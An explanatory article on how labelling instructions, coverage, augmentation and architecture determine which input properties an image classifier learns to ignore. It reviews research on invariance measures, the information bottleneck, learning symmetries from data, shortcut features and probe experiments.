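# How labelling instructions determine which properties a classifier learns to ignore

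## Labelling instructions and what it means for a classifier to ignore a property

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as abusive comments and harmless ones. Many classifiers learn from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled by hand. Annotators follow labelling instructions, which are written definitions, rules and examples that specify what belongs to each class. The instructions also determine, explicitly or by omission, which differences between examples don't affect the label. A classifier trained on the labels may learn to ignore the same differences, but sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes it ignores them for reasons unrelated to the labels.

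The training procedure is called supervised learning, and *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) gives the standard description. The training set consists of pairs (x, y), each an input and its label, and an unknown function f* links the two. The model is another function, with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and an optimisation procedure changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss. The aim is a low error on test examples, which are not used in training. Where people made the labels, f* is in effect whatever annotators do when they follow their instructions. The optimiser never has access to the instructions, so they can affect the model only through which inputs are in the training set and which label each one has.

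In an invented example, a team wants photographs labelled "mug" or "no mug", and the mug may stand at the left, in the middle or at the right of the frame. The labelling instructions divide all possible photographs into two groups, and a photograph with a mug at the left normally falls into the same group as one with the same mug at the right. Position is a *property*, meaning a feature of an input that can vary, such as colour or the verb tense of a text. If moving the mug never changes the label assigned under the instructions, position is a *disregarded property*.

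*Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical set of labelling instructions as containing definitions, synonyms and descriptions of awkward cases, along with example pictures, such as an ordinary two-wheeled motorbike beside a rarer one with three wheels. The team building the dataset writes a draft and expands it when annotators report objects they cannot classify. Few teams publish the final instructions, and Chang and colleagues could not obtain them for COCO, ADE20K or OpenImages, three widely used image datasets. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) surveyed professional annotators and received 298 usable answers. Poor instructions were the most commonly reported cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses of concentration (50%) and poor input data (45%), although annotators may prefer to blame the instructions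 rather than their own attention.

### Four ways instructions can treat a property

The team can tell annotators to disregard position and label a mug "mug" wherever it appears in the frame. Such rules are common. PASCAL VOC, a yearly object-recognition competition that began in 2005, had written guidelines, and Hays reproduces the 2011 version in a university lecture, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*. Annotators were to treat close-fitting mud, snow or clothing as part of the object, to label objects behind glass, and to accept bad lighting as long as they could still recognise the objects. If the collection contains mugs on both the left and the right of the frame, annotators who follow the position rule will give them the same label.

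That proviso matters because a rule about labels adds no photographs. If every mug in the collection stands in the centre, the training data are the same as they would have been without the rule. A property's *coverage* is the range of its values that appear in the labelled examples of a class, and a disregard rule without coverage doesn't change the training data. Coverage in one class is not enough either. Suppose the mugs stand mostly at the left, while the "no mug" photographs mostly have a bowl at the right. Position then helps to predict the label although no rule connects them, and a classifier may learn to use it.

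The team can also say nothing about a property. The VOC guidelines contain no rule about where in the frame an object must stand, so annotators relied on their ordinary understanding of the words. For mugs this is probably harmless, since almost anyone would call a mug at the edge of a picture a mug. The labels are then the same as they would be under an explicit rule to disregard position, so the missing rule makes no difference to training. Saying nothing is less harmless where annotators' habits differ, for example over whether a mug printed on a poster counts as a mug. Without a rule, the labels may contradict one another, or they may agree because the annotators share a habit that nobody wrote down.

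A third option is to *exclude* examples, such as photographs in which the mug is off-centre. The VOC guidelines told annotators to mark collages and pictures with excessive motion blur as bad. Exclusion leaves no evidence about the excluded cases, so every possible behaviour on off-centre mugs fits the training data equally well. Which behaviour the classifier learns then depends on something other than the labels.

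An experiment in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) suggests what may happen then. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and filtered the fine detail (the high spatial frequencies) out of every training image. A network trained on the filtered images became insensitive to fine detail, in the sense that only a large change in the high frequencies would alter its answer. The original images contained fine detail that was useful for telling the classes apart. With that detail removed, the network's inductive bias, its built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, pushed it towards ignoring the whole frequency range. So a classifier can learn to ignore a property without any example showing that the property is irrelevant. This result may not carry over to off-centre mugs, because the filter removed a kind of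 variation from every image in every class, whereas photographs with centred mugs still have spoons and plates near their edges.

Lastly, instructions can make the label *depend* on the property. For example, annotators might be told to mark "mug" only if the mug stands in the left half of the photograph, which would be sensible for a robot arm that reaches only the left half of a table. The data then contain photographs that differ in little except position but have different labels, so a classifier that ignores position must get some of them wrong. This fault is called excessive invariance. Under the VOC guidelines, labels depended on drawing style, because annotators were to label objects in posters and signs if the picture was photorealistic but not if it was a cartoon. Chang and colleagues cite a driving dataset in which labels depended on location, because annotators were told not to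 label vehicles outside the drivable part of the scene.

### Invariance, equivariance and accuracy

Let f be the classifier and t a change to the input, such as moving the mug from left to right and leaving the rest of the scene alone. The classifier is *invariant* to t if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for the photographs x that matter. The last clause is deliberate. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measure invariance over a particular distribution of data, because a user may care only about the images the model will meet in practice. It also pays to check which t an experiment used. Many experiments on "translation" shift the whole picture, background included, which isn't the same as moving the mug.

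The numbers that a network computes at an internal layer for an image x are called activations, written φ(x). Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call φ *equivariant* to t if there is a map M, the same for every image and preferably simple, such that φ(t(x)) ≈ Mφ(x). Equivariance is broader than invariance, which is the special case in which M does nothing. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, slide the same small filters over every part of the picture, so when the mug moves, the pattern of activations moves with it, apart from some disturbance caused by the borders and by sampling. Such a layer keeps information about position in an orderly form.

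Invariance compares f(t(x)) with f(x), whereas accuracy under the change compares f(t(x)) with the correct label. A program that answers "no mug" to everything is perfectly invariant but useless. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks that had learned their invariance or had it built in. Equal accuracy before and after the change doesn't guarantee invariance either. Suppose a model labels 90% of photographs correctly with the mug at the left, and 90% correctly with the same mugs moved to the right. If the errors fall on the same photographs, the two answers always agree. If they fall on different ones, the answers disagree for 20% of the photographs, even though the accuracy figures are the same.

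Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) report a real case of this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. It classified 72.6% of test images correctly and gave the same answer for 70.1% of images after a random shift of up to eight pixels. They then added a training penalty for any difference between the internal representations of two crops of the same image. Accuracy stayed at 72.6%, while the share of unchanged answers rose to 85.6%.

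### Three measures, and a network that passes only one

The simplest measure of invariance is *agreement of outputs*, the share of answers that stay the same after a change to the input. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it is coarse, because a model's confidence can drop a long way before its answer changes. Kvinge and colleagues therefore compare the full set of output probabilities, and *Manitest* (2015) searches for the smallest transformation of an image that changes the classifier's decision.

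The *distance between internal representations* is how far apart a network's activations are for a photograph and for its altered version. A raw distance means little, since one network's activations may be larger numbers than another's. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compute (b − d)/b, where d is the distance between an image and its altered version and b is the distance between two randomly chosen images, one of them altered. A score of 1 means that the alteration left the representation unchanged, and a score of 0 means that it moved the representation as far as swapping in an unrelated picture would. The result can still depend on the choice of distance, as Kvinge and colleagues found when they compared networks with and without pretraining.

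*Decodability* is the accuracy with which a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network, predicts the property. If a probe can predict from the activations whether the mug stood left or right, the activations contain that information, whether or not the network uses it.

A toy mug classifier shows how much these measures can disagree. Its last internal layer has two activations. The first is 1 if there is a mug in the left half of the frame and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for the right half. The final step adds them and outputs "mug" if the sum exceeds one half. A left-hand mug gives (1, 0), a right-hand mug gives (0, 1) and an empty table gives (0, 0). Both mug photographs have a sum of 1, so their outputs agree perfectly. But their activations are √2, about 1.4, apart, while each is only 1 away from the empty table, so moving the mug changes the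 representation more than removing it does. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first recovers the mug's position every time. The output doesn't change because moving the mug lowers one activation by as much as it raises the other, which leaves the sum the same.

Kvinge and colleagues prove the general version. If a network is split into a feature extractor followed by a final classifier, an invariant extractor makes the whole network invariant, but the whole network can be invariant even if the extractor is not. Two inputs whose extracted features are at a distance of zero therefore get the same output, but we can't infer the distance between their features from the fact that their outputs match.

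Trained networks do keep position in this way. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) found a surprising amount of information about absolute position in commonly used networks. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) read a map of image coordinates out of two pretrained networks, VGG16 and ResNet152, and found more position information in the deeper layers. The same read-out module did much worse without a pretrained network in front of it, which is some evidence that the module does not work out the position by itself.

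In *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain*, Graumann, Ciuffi and colleagues (2022) come closer to measuring where an object is, which a map of coordinates does not show. They placed objects in one of four quadrants, on plain or cluttered backgrounds. They trained a probe to distinguish two locations using objects from one category, such as faces, and tested it on another, such as animals, so it could not succeed by memorising what faces on the left look like. In a deep network trained only to categorise objects, information about location increased towards the later layers when the backgrounds were cluttered.

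### Where else invariance comes from

Suppose now that a mug classifier turns out to be invariant to position by all three measures. The labels need not be the reason.

A network's architecture could also explain why it ignores position. Many convolutional networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel of activations (roughly, the responses of one filter) over the whole frame. Information about position can survive this averaging. Islam and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images into the cells of a blank grid and trained a network that ended in pooling to name the cell. It was right 100% of the time, even on a seven-by-seven grid. Shuffling the order of the channels after pooling cut that to about 21%, so the network was encoding position in which channels were active. Because they had trained this network to report location, the result shows that a pooled layer can carry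 position, but not whether it would do so in a network trained on mug labels.

*Data augmentation* can also teach a classifier to ignore a property. Developers add shifted, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images and give each copy its original's label. This acts as a disregard rule written in code, and it also supplies the varied examples needed to learn that rule. It can contradict the written instructions, though. For the robot arm, copies with the mug shifted across the midline would have the wrong labels.

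Coverage also depends on which photographs are collected. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, wanted images that varied in object position and did not favour centred objects. They therefore took personal photographs from flickr, after an earlier edition had included pictures whose objects tended to be large, well lit and central. VOC thus addressed position when collecting images rather than when labelling them.

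Bouchacourt and colleagues tried to compare these sources of invariance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested trained and untrained versions of ResNet-18 and of a vision transformer, a newer design without the sliding filters. Both became invariant to shifts through training, the transformer slightly more so, and standard augmentation added only a little more invariance. Training *reduced* invariance to rotation. They conclude that the training data are the main source of invariance, and their results are good evidence that the architecture is not. But "the data" here means images and labels together, since an untrained network has had neither. The comparison cannot show whether a network ignores position because annotators gave the same label to objects on the left and on the right, or because the photographs had objects all over the frame. To isolate the effect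 of the labels, an experiment has to hold the images, the architecture and the augmentation fixed and change only the labels.

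## What theory says about labels that ignore a property

Labels constrain a classifier only on the labelled examples, so several solutions can fit them even when coverage is good. Suppose the photographs in the mug dataset show mugs at eight positions from left to right, and every photograph is labelled "mug". One classifier that fits these labels responds to a mug shape anywhere in the frame. Another stores a template for each position and outputs "mug" if any template matches. Its answer doesn't change when a mug moves from one of the eight positions to another, but it may fail on a mug halfway between two of them.

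A classifier can therefore learn to ignore a property that does not affect the labels, but it does not have to. Any theory that predicts this invariance must assume something beyond the labels, such as a limit on what the network can store or a tendency for training to produce certain solutions.

### A bound on what a representation can keep

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, work with a limit on information. The mutual information I(a;b) measures, in bits, how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Let x be the input, y its label and z the network's internal representation of x. Let n be a nuisance, meaning a property that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. Suppose also that z keeps everything x reveals about y, and that n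 can affect z only through x. Then

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The proof starts from the fact that y and n affect z only through x, so z can't hold more information about the pair (y, n) than about x, which gives I(z;x) ≥ I(z;y,n). The right-hand side equals I(z;n) + I(z;y|n), where the second term is what z adds about the label once n is known. Because y and n are independent, that term is at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y) because z has kept all the label information. The information z holds about the nuisance is therefore at most the information it holds about x minus the information it holds about the label.

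Suppose there are two equally likely classes, mugs and other objects, at eight equally likely positions, and nothing else varies. The input then carries 4 bits, 1 for the label and 3 for the position. A representation that copies the whole input has I(z;x) = 4, so the bound allows it 3 bits about position, and it has all 3. A representation that keeps only the class and which half of the frame the object is in has 2 bits in total, 1 of them about position. A representation that keeps only the class has 1 bit, so the bound allows it none about position.

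All three representations allow a perfect training score, because a final layer can read the class from any of them. The bound rules out information about position only in the third, which holds no more information than the label requires. Achille and Soatto treat invariance to nuisances as equivalent to keeping as little information as possible. They argue that stacking layers and injecting noise during training push a network to keep less. That pressure comes from the architecture and the training procedure, while the labels determine only which information the network must keep.

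Labelling instructions alone can't guarantee the independence condition, because it depends on the photographs. Suppose mugs now appear in the left half of the frame 75% of the time and other objects 25% of the time. Without the label, an object is equally likely to be in either half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the label reduces this to about 0.81 bits. The label therefore provides about 0.19 bits of information about which half the object is in, even though no instruction mentions position and the annotators have made no mistakes.

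The bound no longer applies. A representation z that keeps only the class has 0.19 bits of information about position, rather than the zero the bound would require. It is still invariant to position, since moving a mug across the frame doesn't change the class and so doesn't change z. Unlike mutual information, invariance in the sense of f(t(x)) = f(x) doesn't depend on how often each kind of photograph occurs. The practical danger is that position is now useful, since a classifier that uses only the object's half of the frame is right 75% of the time. If the network can recognise every mug by its shape, position adds nothing, but if some mugs are hard to make out, it can lower its loss by also using position.

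### The dispute over compression

The bound leaves open whether ordinary training makes I(z;x) small. According to information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015, it does. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for the effect in small fully connected networks with the tanh activation function, which squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) recounts that a layer's information about both the input and the label rose early in training. Its information about the input then fell, in a phase that became known as compression. Supporters of the theory credited compression with the networks' good performance on new examples. If compression were general, labels that ignore position might be enough to make a network discard it, given sufficient training.

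In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe et al. (2018) replaced tanh with ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the compression phase disappeared. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the estimated information about the input seemed to rise steadily in every ReLU layer, and fell only in a last layer that squashed its values at both ends. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Saxe et al. also reproduced the original compression with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. Randomness in training therefore did not cause the compression, contrary to another claim of the theory.

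Part of the difficulty is defining the mutual information between a network's inputs and its activations. A network without noise gives almost any two different inputs at least slightly different activations, and the *Critical Review* shows that the true mutual information is then infinite. Researchers therefore sorted activations into bins and calculated the information in the bin numbers. When a tanh network's weights grow, its activations move towards −1 and 1 and more of them share a bin, so the estimate falls. Bin size strongly affects the result, as *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes in its review of the field. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), supporters of the theory replied that Saxe et al. had estimated mutual information incorrectly.

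Later experiments gave mixed results on compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression with estimators that adjust to the activations. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* cites a study of ReLU networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Those networks did not compress under ordinary training, but they did when the experimenters added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This result fits Achille and Soatto's account better than it fits a general law of compression, because the pressure to discard information came from a penalty used in addition to the labels.

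The newest work, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), avoids the estimation problem by measuring how well a linear decoder can reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output. The score is the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. The paper tested nine convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the start of the network. By the last such layer, it recovered only 10% to 40% in seven of the nine networks.

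But much of this loss comes from the shape of the layers. A layer must lose something if it has fewer outputs than its input has independent directions of variation. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights and compared the scores. The difference between trained and random weights varied across architectures. When they copied single characteristics of the trained weights onto random ones, some tended to raise recoverability and others lowered it. So nine years after the original experiment, there is still no general answer to whether training discards information about the input. Their measure also treats one layer at a time and doesn't separate an object's position from its appearance.

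The total information a network keeps about its input, I(z;x), may be the wrong quantity to measure for a disregarded property. A network could discard position while learning about colour and texture, so that I(z;x) rises as I(z;n) falls. Saxe et al. found this pattern in a task where only part of the input was relevant to the label. The hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part even when the total information about the input kept rising, and they did so while the network was learning to fit the labels, not in a separate phase. Of the findings in this literature, this one most supports the idea that labels can teach a network what to ignore. However, the task had a clear division between relevant and irrelevant inputs, which photographs of mugs don't have.

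### When one class lacks a pose

Bounds on information don't describe how a network handles examples unlike those it has seen. Training data rarely covers every variation of a property, and a team may hope that if the labels disregard the property for every class, only a few classes will need full coverage. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, examine this for rotation. Some classes appear in every orientation during training, while another class is missing one, and they ask whether the network will recognise that class in the missing orientation.

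The theory starts from the known result that extremely wide networks behave like a simpler method called kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) is a similarity score for two inputs. Kernel regression predicts a new input's label from the training labels, using the similarities to weight them. The network's architecture determines the kernel, and training doesn't change it in the limit of infinite width.

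Perin and Deny take one image from each of two classes, label one class +1 and the other −1, and rotate each image in equal steps through a full circle. The rotated versions of an image form its *orbit*. Within an orbit, the similarity of two images depends only on the angle between them. Perin and Deny interleave the two orbits so the labels alternate, and arrange all pairwise similarities in a matrix K. Ideally, each row of K is the row above it shifted by one place. For real digits this holds only roughly, so they average along the diagonals to make it exact.

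Fourier analysis splits such a matrix into frequencies, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the similarities vary at that frequency. Labels that flip at every step form the highest frequency there is. If one image is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩,

where λ_N is the eigenvalue at the highest frequency and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. The formula follows from a standard identity for kernel regression, in which the error on a missing point i, with label included, is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The alternating labels are an eigenvector of K, which gives the numerator, and every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of 1/λ. An error below 1 leaves the prediction on the correct side of zero.

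Pictures of a mug and a bowl, each in two poses, give a simple example. Let each picture have similarity 1 with itself, b with the other pose of the same object, and a with either picture of the other object. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, and the last belongs to the alternating pattern. With b = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the error on a missing mug pose is about 0.57, so the classifier labels it correctly. With b = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the turned mug resembles the bowls more than it resembles the upright mug. The error is then about 3.15, and the classifier outputs "bowl".

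The bowls appeared in both poses in each case, but this didn't help with the missing mug. The formula has no term through which seeing bowls in every pose could show that pose is irrelevant to mugs. Classifying the missing image correctly depends on local resemblance. It helps if the classes are far apart under the kernel, which makes λ_N large. It also helps if the rotations are closely spaced, so that the missing image has near neighbours with the right label. Dense sampling drives some eigenvalues towards zero, which makes the average of 1/λ large and the error small.

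Perin and Deny tested the prediction on MNIST. They made rotated copies of every digit at 8 angles, withheld the upright pose of one class, and trained on 90% of the remaining images. They used a multi-layer perceptron (a plain fully connected network), a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and repeated the test with each of the ten digits as the withheld class. On ordinary test images, accuracy closely followed accuracy on the training set. On the withheld pose it was considerably lower for all three architectures, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy rose gradually as they added angles, without the sudden jump one would expect if the networks had learned to ignore rotation.

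An architecture with the invariance built in avoids the problem. In Perin and Deny's setting, a digit that leaves one edge re-enters at the other, so a convolutional network that ends in global average pooling gives all shifted copies of an image the same representation. The formula then predicts zero error, which is what they found on shifted digits. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer failed to generalise well in the same test, so sliding filters alone were not enough. For rotation, pooling gave remarkably low errors but did not guarantee them. Perin and Deny suspect the errors were low because rotated copies share local structure, but they have no full explanation.

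How far this extends to practical networks is uncertain, because the theory assumes a frozen kernel, while real networks of ordinary width can change which inputs they treat as similar during training. Perin and Deny accept that such networks may learn some symmetries, and their own test used small images of digits. Petrini studied networks that learn their own features and found that success depends on the kind of property. Shallow fully connected networks could learn to ignore a fixed linear direction in the input, roughly a weighted sum of pixels that has no bearing on the label, but they could do poorly with rotations and smooth deformations. In an artificial task, deep networks learned layer by layer that different low-level patterns could stand for the same higher-level feature. Networks can therefore learn some invariances from labels, but the results with rotated digits suggest that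 a network that ignores a property in one class may not ignore it in another. Experiments with large and small classes test a similar question in networks trained on photographs.

The prediction changes when the training data contain every transformed copy of every example. Perin and Deny report two theoretical results from 2024 for this case, by Gerken and Kessel for infinitely wide networks and by Nordenfors and Flinth for finite ones. Both concern ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random starting weights. The ensemble becomes equivariant even on inputs outside the training set, so if rotation doesn't change the class label, it doesn't change the ensemble's output either. The intuition is that if the starting weights aren't biased towards any orientation, each network is as likely to occur as its rotated counterpart, and their individual biases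 cancel in the average. A single network's biases don't cancel in this way, so even complete coverage with perfectly consistent labels gives a weaker assurance for one network than for an average over many. Perin and Deny also cite Moskalev and colleagues (2023), who found that networks trained on augmented data may not be equivariant away from the training distribution.

### Ignoring differences that matter

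Labels can also allow a network to ignore a property that the instructions make decisive. Suppose annotators follow an instruction to label an object "mug" only if it has a handle, and every mug in the collection happens to be red while nothing else is. A classifier that uses only colour would fit all their labels, but it would also call a red bowl a mug.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, trace this to the usual loss function for classification. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and minimising it pushes the model to extract information about the label. Divide a network's final representation into a part z_s, which determines the answer, and a part z_n, which the classifier doesn't use. If together they preserve the whole input, then

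I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

In the mug example, the label carries 1 bit of information, and colour provides all of it. The second term is therefore zero, and adding the handle to z_s can't reduce the loss further. A model can minimise cross-entropy using any set of features sufficient to predict the label, even if the label also depends on other features. Experiments are needed to show whether training also suppresses the unused features or leaves them alone.

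Jacobsen and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which each training image had one extra pixel whose location revealed the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors on the training set. On test images without the pixel, its error rate was 73.8%, although the digits were still plainly visible. When the clue was a background texture that matched the digit in training and was random at test time, the error rate reached 87.8%. These datasets were designed to offer an easy substitute for the digit's shape, so the results show how bad the effect can be but don't measure how common it is.

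In a second experiment, without a planted clue, the researchers built an *invertible* network, which allowed them to reconstruct the input exactly from the final activations. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of standard networks such as ResNet-18 (30.4%). The researchers combined z_s from one image with z_n from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the same scores for all 1,000 classes as the first. They produced nearly the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for suitable changes to the pixels. These pictures were artificial, and a network could fail on them without failing on many photographs. But they show that a network can have good test accuracy even if its outputs ignore most of what a person would use to name the object.

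As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues added a second classifier that predicts the label from z_n, and trained the main network to make those predictions fail. This moves label information out of the unused part. For the invertible network, the error rate on digits without the telltale pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

Training for robustness can make a network ignore even more. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer, and many researchers tried to prevent this by training networks to keep the same answer under every change smaller than some size ε. Like augmentation, this acts as a rule about what to disregard. The rule is wrong wherever a change smaller than ε alters the image's true class.

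*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that changing 20 pixels in an MNIST image could turn a 3 into a 5. The researchers altered digits by program and by hand and asked 40 people to label the results. On images that people read as a different digit after a few pixels were changed, an ordinary network agreed with the new reading 80% of the time. Five networks designed for robustness agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. One network came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 hand-altered images within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the correct label never changed within the limit.

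A better measure of the size of a change would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone with such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The faulty rule did little harm to ordinary test scores, partly because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the dataset has few of the borderline shapes on which the rule fails. The dataset also contains clues that survive large changes to an image but don't define the digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels identifies an 8 fairly well in MNIST, though it would presumably be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues tried to weaken such clues by rotating and shifting the training images. The resulting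 networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than a network with no robustness training.

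## Experiments that change the label and keep the images

An annotator could label a picture of a red striped triangle "red", "striped" or "triangle", depending on the instructions. Training a separate network for each kind of label, on the same kind of pictures, isolates the effect of the labels.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran this experiment on two sets of artificial images. Each image in the first set, Trifeature, shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The object is tilted by up to 45 degrees and placed at random in the frame. The second set uses Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of Ts. The label can name either the large letter (the "shape") or the small one (the "texture").

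The experiments trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, to report one property at a time. Every experiment used the same initial weights and uncropped images. The Trifeature training set had 3,430 images covering seven values of each property, and the three properties varied independently, so an object's colour did not predict its shape. The validation images included values of the unreported properties that were absent from the network's training images. A network trained on colour, for example, had to name the colours of unfamiliar shapes.

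Hermann and Lampinen then froze each network and trained linear probes to read every property from its upper layers. In AlexNet, they probed the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. In ResNet-50, they probed the activations immediately before and after global average pooling. They also probed untrained networks in the same way to see whether training had made a property easier or harder to read.

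### What the labels raise and lower

The untrained networks already carried a good deal of information. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture. For the Navon letters, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer were more than 60% accurate for both properties, compared with 4.3% by chance. In ResNet-50, their accuracy was about 25% before pooling and slightly lower after it.

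AlexNet's scores fell across the fully connected layers, perhaps partly because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 29 units each for Trifeature and 95 for the letters. They left the effect of width open.

Training on a property made it easier for probes to read than in the untrained network, unless they could already read it perfectly. Probes could read the trained property well at every layer tested. The other properties became harder to read than before training, but probes still did better than chance, which is 14.3% for Trifeature. In AlexNet, these other properties were easiest to read at the last convolutional layer and became harder to read with each layer after that. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

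This is good evidence that labels affect what a network ignores, because the same property became easier or harder to read depending on whether the labels used it. It's less clear that labels are enough by themselves, because all of these image networks were trained with a small weight decay, the penalty that made ReLU networks compress in the MNIST study. The labels may determine which properties fade, with the penalty causing some of the fading.

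### Suppressing a property and discarding it

A probe's accuracy can fall even if the network keeps some information about the property. The toy mug classifier from the first section had two final activations, (1, 0) for a mug at the left and (0, 1) for a mug at the right, and its answer depended only on their sum. Suppose further training changes these to (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). The answer stays the same because the sum is still 1. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first now gets 0.02 or −0.02, which is enough to identify the side if nothing else varies. But if changes in lighting move each activation independently by 0.1 in either direction, the probe will often be wrong. The network has *suppressed* position, which means that position now accounts for little of the variation in the activations and is harder to read.

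If training instead gives (0.5, 0.5) for both mugs, the network has *discarded* position, and no probe can recover it. The information bound in the previous section concerns discarding, because it limits what a representation contains in any form. A linear probe measures how easily one simple method can extract the information. The above-chance scores on disregarded properties therefore show that the networks hadn't discarded them completely, but not how much of the loss was information that was gone and how much was information a linear probe could no longer extract.

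### When colour predicts a label defined by shape

In the experiments so far, only one property predicted the label. Hermann and Lampinen also made training sets in which two properties matched perfectly, so that every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. They then probed the networks with images in which the properties were independent again.

When colour and shape both predicted every label, probes could read colour almost perfectly from a trained AlexNet, but shape much less well. At the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, shape was harder to read than in an untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to read, and texture fell below its untrained level at the last convolutional layer. The rankings were the same in ResNet-50. In each pair, the property that was easier to read before training was also easier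 to read afterwards.

A team that tells its annotators to label by shape may therefore run into the red-mug problem from the previous section, and will probably get a classifier that depends mostly on colour. Shape may also be harder to recover afterwards, for instance by retraining the last layer, than if the network had never trained on these pictures.

A classifier can learn to separate the two properties if some training images are exceptions to the correlation. In another set of runs, one property always determined the label, and the second matched it in between 10% of images (no correlation, with ten possible values) and 90%. The property that determined the label always became easier to read. The second stayed as easy to read as in an untrained model or became harder, by roughly the same amount at most strengths of correlation. It became slightly easier to read only when the match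 reached 90%, which left about 490 exceptions among the 4,900 training images. A team worried about red triangles may therefore gain more from collecting some blue ones than from rewriting the rule about colour, though the number needed for photographs could be very different.

These runs had no labelling errors, so the defining property predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen tested imperfect predictors in a simpler setting, with inputs that were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard cue, whether two particular digits were the same or different. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy cue's match rate from 50% to 100%. A five-layer fully connected network trained on 256 examples relied more on the easy cue than on the hard one even when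 the easy cue matched the label only 80% of the time.

A network could similarly learn colour if annotators apply a subtle criterion correctly in 90% of cases and colour happens to agree with 80% of their labels, even though it would be right more often if it learned the criterion. But a training set of 256 examples is tiny, and with more data the network might find the harder cue.

Probes could read the easy cue fairly well even when it didn't help predict the label, but they could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes with 2,048 training examples did little better than linear ones, so this network came closer to discarding a cue than any in the image experiments. Yet probes could still read single digits of the input with about 80% accuracy. If a probe reads two digits at that accuracy and its errors are independent, it will be right about whether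 they match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A network can therefore lose a criterion while keeping much of the information needed to compute it.

### Why position can become easier to read

In the university lecture *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*, Yamins (2025) describes a network from work he published in 2016 with Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo. As the network learned to categorise objects, its activations gave increasingly accurate estimates of an object's horizontal position. Estimates of position, size and rotation also improved from each layer to the next. If training suppressed whatever the labels don't use, the position estimates should have become worse.

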